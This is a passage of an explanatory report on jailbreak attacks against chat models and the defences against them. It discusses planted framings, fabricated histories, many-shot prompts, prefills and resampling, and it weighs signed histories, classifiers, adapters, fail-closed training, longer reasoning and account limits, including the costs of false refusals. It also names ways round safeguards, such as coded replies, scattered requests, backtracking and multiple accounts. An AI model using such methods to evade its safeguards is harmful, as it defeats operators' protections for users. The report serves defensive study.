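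A cap like this removes a planted framing along with everything else the user has written. In the earlier example, the conversation would end well before the framing filled even a 4,096-token window. But users also lose the context of any legitimate task that takes more than a few questions. Microsoft gave no figures for how often long sessions went wrong, so we can't tell from this episode how large the problem was.

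### A framing that outlives its text

The replies that a model wrote under a framing stay in the history after the framing is deleted, and they can work as examples, much like the fabricated exchanges in many-shot jailbreaking. If the library assistant has discussed nine endings for the reader's guide, the conversation still shows it discussing endings after the original proposal is deleted.

In the 4,096-token example, the window holds 11 exchanges once the framing is gone. The ninth reply, the last one the model writes with the framing in view, therefore stays in the window until the end of the 19th exchange. By then the model has written ten more replies with earlier ones as examples. In principle, the behaviour could continue indefinitely, with each reply imitating the ones before.

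Based on their tests of the Context Compliance Attack, Russinovich and Salem remark that once a model had given restricted information on one topic, it might become progressively more likely to reveal related details. They report no rates for second or third requests, and no comparison with the same requests in a new conversation.

The results on false histories make the remark plausible, but they also suggest that a few mild replies have more effect than a few openly harmful ones. A model's own replies may therefore sustain a framing best if they move gradually towards what it would refuse.

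Wang and colleagues have some indirect evidence that a copy of a text can remain in a conversation after the original is dropped. Keeping only the last five turns preserved at most 0.4% of the rules they had inserted at the start of a history, but 17.5% of the rules that already belonged to real coding tasks. In some of the sessions with those existing rules, the agent had repeated the rule while it worked, so a recent copy remained after the original was gone. The two sets of rules also differed in other ways, and both were harmless.

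Other influences can also counteract self-reinforcement. In Li and colleagues' experiment, the model's early replies followed its instruction and stayed in the conversation as examples, yet the model still drifted towards the other speaker. The drift might be weaker when a user plants a framing, because the user would normally write messages that fit it, but Li and colleagues did not test this.

Safety training pulls against the framing as well. Suppose the library assistant has a 5% chance of returning to its normal behaviour at each reply. The probability that it keeps to the framing for 20 replies in a row is then

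0.95^20 ≈ 0.36

Once the model refuses, the refusal also stays in the conversation history and can help end the framing through the same process that sustained it.

A direct test would take a conversation in which a framing had worked and continue it in four versions: with everything intact, with the framing removed, with the replies written under it removed, and with both removed. If the success rate stayed high with only the framing removed, the replies would be enough to sustain the behaviour. The same test with an operator's instruction in place of the framing would show whether a model's good conduct can also continue after the instruction that first produced it is removed.

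### What larger windows change

A larger window keeps all early text for longer, whoever wrote it. The million-token window in the example holds the framing for about 300 times as many exchanges as the 4,096-token one. It also holds the replies written under the framing, which can accumulate as examples. But the window size only limits how long the text can stay, and the text may lose its influence much sooner.

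How much a larger window helps legitimate instructions depends on whether the software always keeps them. In a chat service that always keeps the system message, the operator's instructions are never cut, so a larger window mainly preserves what the user has added, including planted framings. In an agent that receives its rules through ordinary messages, a larger window protects the rules too, because the software compacts the conversation less often. When Salle and colleagues set the limit at 160,000 tokens, the two GPT models averaged 15 to 28 compactions per run. At 380,000 tokens, they and Claude Opus 4.6 averaged between 0.7 and 2.

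Fewer compactions do not guarantee a smaller loss, because each one has more text to summarise. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests, about 90% of rules remained after a 10,000-token history was summarised. With 100,000 tokens, the best open-weight summariser kept about 36%. If a program compacted the same conversation ten times and kept 90% of the rules each time, about 35% (0.9^10) would remain, nearly the same as after the single 100,000-token compaction. This calculation assumes that every rule is equally likely to be lost each time, and Wang and colleagues did not test repeated compaction.

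Losing a rule also harms a legitimate user more than losing a framing harms an attacker. An attacker who wants endings from the library assistant can see when the framing has stopped working and type it again. A librarian who told an agent to leave reservations alone may not learn that the instruction has been lost until the agent cancels one. If we consider only persistence, larger context windows therefore probably help legitimate users more than attackers, at least where the software does not pin the users' rules. A separate drawback of larger windows is that they leave room for many-shot prompts and padding.

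## Which defences work, and what do they cost?

An operator can defend a chat model at four points: in the conversation history, at the model's input and output, inside the model, and at the user's account. Most of these defences also block some harmless requests, use more computing power or remove a feature that developers rely on.

### Protecting the history

The Context Compliance Attack works because the server accepts whatever conversation history the client sends. Russinovich and Salem propose two remedies. The operator can keep the history on its own server, as chat sites already do, or sign it cryptographically and reject any history with an invalid signature.

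A signature is a short code that only someone with a secret key K can produce. Russinovich and Salem don't specify what it should cover, and the choice matters. If the server signed each reply separately, a programmer could still delete a refusal or move genuine replies from one conversation to another. A safer scheme includes the previous code in each new one. For user message u_i and reply a_i, the server computes

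s_i = Sign(K, s_{i−1}, u_i, a_i)

and sends s_i with the reply. The client later returns the history with its codes, and the server checks them. If a programmer changes one word of what the library assistant said, or removes an exchange from the middle, the codes no longer match.

Both remedies stop fabricated assistant turns, including many-shot prompts built from separate turns, and Tang and colleagues' trick of deleting the warnings from a model's real replies. Anthropic's block on prefill separately stops attackers from writing the start of the current reply. Neither remedy protects against resampling. Signatures also don't stop an attacker from backtracking to just before a refusal and continuing from there, because the shortened conversation is still genuine and its codes remain valid. A server that stores the conversation could block backtracking, but users would lose the "regenerate"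 button.

A more serious weakness is that neither remedy covers dialogue typed into a user message. The server can verify what the assistant said, but a user can still type an imaginary conversation. Miao and colleagues' false history worked almost as well in a single user message, so blocking fabricated turns may reduce an attacker's success only slightly.

Open-weight models are also unprotected, because whoever runs the model controls the server. Russinovich and Salem suggest changing such models so that they reject unsigned history themselves. It is hard to see how this would work, because someone running such a model at home would need access to the signing key to sign the model's real replies, and could then use it to sign false ones.

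Russinovich and Salem expect the cost of storing every user's history to be significant, and say signatures would scale better. Both remedies would also stop honest developers from writing assistant turns to show the model a format or to continue a conversation that began with another model. Agent software that compacts a conversation on the client's side would also invalidate the signatures. If the operator made an exception for summaries, an attacker could put the false history in a summary.

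### Checking what goes in and what comes out

An operator can instead leave the history alone and have a separate program check the text. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes Anthropic's version, which starts from a "constitution", a list of rules in ordinary language about what is permitted and what is restricted. The library's constitution might permit discussion of a novel's opening chapters but restrict revealing the murderer's identity. A model without refusal training writes example requests and answers for each rule. The researchers then translate and reword the examples, add known jailbreaks, and fine-tune language models on the results to act as classifiers.

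An input classifier reads the prompt. After each token the model writes, an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete reply will be harmful. If the estimate passes a threshold, the software stops the reply.

A fabricated history doesn't affect an output classifier that reads only the reply. The chat model draws its reply y from P(y | x), where x is the conversation, so false turns in x can change the reply. The classifier's score s(y) depends only on y. If the library assistant writes that the gardener did it, the score is the same whether the reader asked once or planted 200 false exchanges first. The same is true of padding, prefills and planted framings, if the classifier scores the whole reply. Resampling is different, because each new harmful reply is another one the classifier might miss.

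#### The 2025 results

Sharma and colleagues tested a prototype by inviting 405 people to attack it for rewards of up to $15,000. About 183 took an active part, for an estimated 4,720 hours. They looked for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on nearly all questions in a field. The test used ten target questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. None of the 113 reports submitted answered all ten with even half the detail of an unguarded model. No successful attack used many-shot jailbreaking. The most successful ones reworded questions until they seemed harmless or produced very long answers that scored points by volume.

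The prototype was impractical because it refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude's website. The researchers built an improved version with rules about chemical weapons and tested it automatically. Jailbreaks succeeded 86% of the time on Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers. The classifiers raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points, or about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, and increased computation by 23.7%. The people who spent thousands of hours testing the prototype did not attack the improved version, so their results don't apply to it.

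Even at a low rate, false refusals can outnumber attacks. Suppose 10 of every 100,000 conversations are real attempts to get weapons information. A classifier that catches 95% of them and wrongly refuses 0.38% of the rest would stop nine or ten attackers and about 380 other people. False refusals also mainly affect people with honest reasons to discuss the subject. Sharma and colleagues found a more noticeable increase in refusals for chemistry questions.

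#### Reading the reply in context

A classifier that checks only the reply can miss one whose meaning depends on the conversation. If a reader and the library assistant agree to call each suspect by the name of a flower, "It was the tulip" reveals the ending, but the classifier can't detect that. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, found that attackers had beaten the earlier design with coded replies like this, and by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text. Such disguises also make the model less capable. Two attacks that scattered the request and disguised the answer reduced Claude Opus 4's score on a difficult science test from 74% to 32% in one case and 49% in the other.

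Their remedy is an exchange classifier, which scores the response together with the conversation, s(x, y), instead of the response alone, s(y). Its input includes the agreement about the flowers, but also the fabricated history, so a false conversation could in principle influence the score. A classifier is less exposed than a chat model because it is trained to judge the conversation rather than continue it.

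The exchange classifier cost 50% more than the earlier design, so the researchers added a cheap first check that passes suspicious exchanges to a more expensive one. If the first check costs c_1, the second costs c_2, and a share f of the traffic goes on to the second, the average cost is

c_1 + f × c_2

In the two-stage system, the first classifier uses about a third as much compute as the second and passes on about 10% of traffic. If the second classifier's compute, c_2, is set to 1, the average is 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43. The final system replaces the first classifier with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to internal activity that the chat model has already computed while writing. The probe adds almost no compute and passes on 5.5% of traffic, so the average falls to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of what it was.

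| System | High-risk jailbreaks found | Red-team queries | Computing cost (earlier design = 100) | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two-stage classifiers | 5 | 569,000 | 27.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 1 | 198,000 | 3.5 | 0.050% |

A high-risk jailbreak here is a method that got the model to answer more than five of eight weapons questions with at least half the detail of an unguarded model. No method got the final system to answer all eight. If the earlier design added 23.7% to the cost of running the model, as in the 2025 study, the final system would add less than 1%. This estimate is rough because the two studies used different models.

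The reduction in computing is well supported, but the gain in security is less certain. At the earlier design's rate, 198,000 queries would have produced an average of 3.7 high-risk jailbreaks, with about a 12% chance of one or none. The new techniques also account for little of the drop in refusal rate that the paper reports, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%, because its own version of the earlier design had a rate of only 0.073%.

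Expert attackers outside the reward programme found universal jailbreaks for the two-stage system, using automated tools and considerable effort. The classifiers also cover only the subjects in their constitution, so a system built to block questions about weapons won't stop requests for help with fraud.

A long prompt of fabricated examples might mislead the probe more easily than a separate classifier, because the probe relies on the chat model's internal state. According to Chen, Zhang and colleagues, such examples push that state towards the region for harmless questions. Cunningham and colleagues' analysis of the probe on recorded jailbreaks does not settle whether the probe is more vulnerable, because they cut the conversations to 20,000 tokens, far fewer than in the longest many-shot prompts.

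### Changing the model

Changing the model can improve its replies, which a classifier can only stop. Developers already train models to refuse later in a reply and to resist many-shot prompts. Several newer methods aim to make models resist a wider range of attacks.

#### Constitutional adapters

The simplest way to make a model more careful is to add a safety instruction to its system message, and this works well for short prompts. Lowet and Kurzeja tested how well it works when up to 65,536 tokens of a 1908 book about horses separate the instruction from a known jailbreak. They mainly used Qwen3.5-4B, a small open model. The instruction became less effective as this padding grew, and with enough padding the model resisted the jailbreak less well than it did with the same padding and no instruction.

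Lowet and Kurzeja expected the benefit to shrink because models attend less to distant text. That explains why an instruction might become useless, but not why it would become harmful. Padding also changed how often the model resisted when there was no instruction, from 45% of attempts with no padding to 53% with 8,192 tokens and 36% with 65,536.

Their alternative, the constitutional adapter, takes the defence out of the text. They used Claude Opus 5 to write about 18,000 documents, some giving difficult advice and some telling stories, that follow the principles in Anthropic's published constitution for Claude. They fine-tuned a small set of extra parameters on these documents, then a second set on similar documents based on a handbook about careful work with no ethical content. Subtracting the second set from the first removes the effects of style and format and leaves mostly the effect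 of the principles. In the version that changes the model's weights W, the result is

W + α (ΔW_constitution − ΔW_control)

where α sets the strength. Another version changes the model's internal activity instead. Both act at every token, however far back the system message is, and neither lost its effect as the padding grew. The same was true of refusal steering, an older method that pushes the model's internal activity in a direction associated with refusing.

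| Defence on Qwen3.5-4B | 75 randomly varied attempts | PAIR | Crescendo | ActorAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76% | 44% | 99% | 95% |
| Safety instruction | 16% | 26% | 96% | 90% |
| Refusal steering | 24% | 4% | 91% | 88% |
| Adapter in the weights | 13% | 3% | 75% | 59% |

These are attack success rates, with the adapter's averaged over three training runs. PAIR uses another model to refine a single prompt, while Crescendo and ActorAttack are multi-turn attacks. The adapter had the lowest rate in every column, although its leads over the safety instruction on repeated attempts and over refusal steering on PAIR are within the margin of error. Crescendo still succeeded against it on three quarters of requests on average, with rates from 65% to 83% across the training runs.

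The adapters increased refusals of harmless requests by 10 to 18 percentage points, somewhat more than the safety instructions did, and made the model worse at programming and at using tools. The requests were chosen to look dangerous, so ordinary users would probably see a smaller increase. Lowet and Kurzeja did not test any model above 8 billion parameters, and they suspect that adapters would add less to a model whose developer already trains it on such principles.

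#### Fail-closed alignment

Jailbreak prompts seem to weaken the same internal direction that abliteration removes, but they leave the weights unchanged. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, found that six attacks all weakened activity along this direction, by up to 83%. They call a model "fail-open" if it complies when one part of its defence fails.

The direction r is the difference between the model's average internal state for harmful requests and for harmless ones. To remove it from a state h, the researchers subtract the part of h that points along r:

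h − (h · r / ‖r‖²) r

Their method finds such a direction, removes it, and trains the model to refuse harmful requests without it. It then finds the direction the model now relies on, removes both, and trains again. This continues for ten rounds, and the model has to learn a new way of refusing each time. The library assistant would in effect learn several separate reasons not to reveal an ending, so an argument against one would leave the others in place.

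On Llama 3 8B, this training produced redundancy. The trained model still complied with only 1% of harmful requests after all ten directions were removed. A comparison model, trained by removing only the newest direction in each round, complied with 97% when all ten were removed. Across five models and six attacks, the average attack success rate was 1.6%, compared with 2.1% for latent adversarial training, the best competing defence. The difference was not statistically significant.

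Coalson and Hong also tested the trained models against Hughes and colleagues' random variations, with up to 7,200 attempts per request.

| Training | Llama 2 7B, 1,200 attempts | Llama 2 7B, 7,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 1,200 attempts | Gemma 2 2B, 7,200 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 91.4% | 98% | 73.9% | 82% |
| Late refusals (Qi and colleagues' method) | 40.7% | 58% | 7.8% | 12% |
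| Latent adversarial training | 9.6% | 20% | 6.0% | 10% |
| DeepRefusal | 11.7% | 24% | 1.3% | 8% |
| Fail-closed | 8.4% | 14% | 7.5% | 12% |

DeepRefusal removes one refusal direction at random places in the model during training and also trains against prefills. DeepRefusal and latent adversarial training did slightly better than the fail-closed method on Gemma 2 2B. Every rate at 7,200 attempts is a multiple of 2%, which suggests the test used 50 requests. If so, 8% and 12% differ by two requests, too few to rank these methods. The drop from 98% to 14% is far too large to be chance.

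The fail-closed method doesn't reliably stop prefills. It reduced their average success rate from 49.6% to 21.7%, but on Llama 3 8B they still succeeded more than 83% of the time. Someone with the weights can also look for new directions to remove. On the trained Llama 3 8B, one such search raised compliance with plain harmful requests from zero to 17%.

Each training step takes about twice as much compute as in ordinary fine-tuning, compared with 11 times as much for latent adversarial training. On harmless questions that sound dangerous, the rate of compliance fell from 98% to 92% for Llama 3 8B and from 72% to 46% for Llama 2 7B. The 50 test questions came from XSTest, which also supplied 200 of the training examples, so the models may refuse unfamiliar harmless questions more often than these figures suggest. Coalson and Hong did not test reasoning models, which may refuse through different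 internal mechanisms.

#### More time to reason

A model that reasons before answering may detect that something is wrong with the conversation. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues at OpenAI, 2025) tested the effect of longer reasoning on two early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, without training them against any attack. One test used a many-shot prompt designed to make the model give a wrong answer to an arithmetic problem, such as 42 whatever the question. Longer reasoning made this attack less successful, and in many of the study's tests the success rate fell towards zero.

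The result did not hold reliably for harmful requests. The attacker often found a wording for which an answer did not clearly break the rules, and more reasoning didn't help. Zaremba and colleagues attribute this to ambiguity in the rules. The library assistant can check whether a reply breaks a rule against naming the murderer. But if the rule is not to "spoil the plot", it could reason at length about whether a list of the surviving characters is allowed and still reach the wrong conclusion.

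Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found the same division in open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters when they varied the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens. With more reasoning, the rate at which QwQ-32B ignored instructions hidden in a document rose from about 35% to 75%, and the rate at which it kept a secret from its system message rose from about 60% to 80%. Refusals of harmful requests hardly changed. Qwen3 8B refused about 70% of them at every limit.

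Longer reasoning can also do harm if the attacker can read it. Wu and colleagues treat each token of reasoning as another chance for the model to reveal something harmful, so the formula for repeated attempts applies. If the chance is one in 20,000 per token, the chance that the model does so at least once is 0.5% for 100 tokens and 55% for 16,000. When they judged the reasoning instead of the final answer, the share of harmful requests that the models handled safely fell by 20 to 40 percentage points as the reasoning grew. The operator of the library's website can hide the reasoning, but people who run an open-weight model can read all of it.

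*Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) offers a more general explanation, proposing that extra reasoning helps more when the attack resembles the model's training data. It also reports that extra reasoning adds most to models that are already robust. On this view, reasoning makes safety training more effective but cannot replace it. This also fits Fu and colleagues' finding that, when a harmful request was split into fragments, GPT-OSS 120B replied safely more often with more reasoning. Reasoning could help the model recognise a request that it had already been trained to refuse.

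Raising the reasoning limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens lets the model reason up to 160 times as much on every request, including harmless ones. But unlike most defences, the extra reasoning also improves the model's ordinary answers.

### Limiting attempts

Some attacks depend on repeated attempts, so an operator can limit how often each account may retry. A generous limit achieves little, because Hughes and colleagues' random variations succeeded on 41% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet within 100 attempts. The power law for that model implies that about 18% would succeed within ten. The limit has to apply to similar requests as well as identical ones, because every variation is a different message.

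Counting blocked requests is more practical than counting all requests. Suppose a classifier wrongly blocks 0.05% of harmless messages, and the operator suspends an account after five blocks. A user who sends 1,000 harmless messages will have 0.5 blocked on average. If these mistakes are independent, about one such user in 5,800 will reach five blocks. An attacker who succeeds in 1% of attempts and is blocked in the rest has about a 5% chance of succeeding before the suspension, compared with 63% for 100 unrestricted attempts.

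These figures are calculated, not measured on a real service, and they assume that mistakes are independent, which is unlikely. A chemistry teacher whose first question triggers the classifier will probably trigger it again. An attacker can also open more accounts. Twenty accounts with five attempts each bring the attacker back to 100 attempts and a 63% chance of success.

Monitoring across attempts might still catch the most determined attackers. People testing Anthropic's final classifier system made about 198,000 attempts in 1,736 hours, or 114 an hour. The one high-risk jailbreak took 30 hours to find, or about 3,400 attempts at that pace. An ordinary account with thousands of messages about weapons, many of them blocked, would be conspicuous long before then. Testers could continue after a block, so the published results may underestimate how well the classifiers would work when combined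 with account suspensions.

Lowet and Kurzeja suggest raising the strength α of a constitutional adapter for a user who keeps attempting jailbreaks. The model would then refuse more readily but still answer ordinary questions, so a mistaken suspicion would do less harm than if the operator suspended the account.

Such limits are harder to apply when many people share one account. If the library reaches its model through a company's API, all its readers may use the library's account. One reader who keeps trying jailbreaks could then make the assistant stricter for everyone, or get the whole library suspended. The company can avoid this only if the library sends a separate identifier for each reader, and it has to trust the library to do so honestly.
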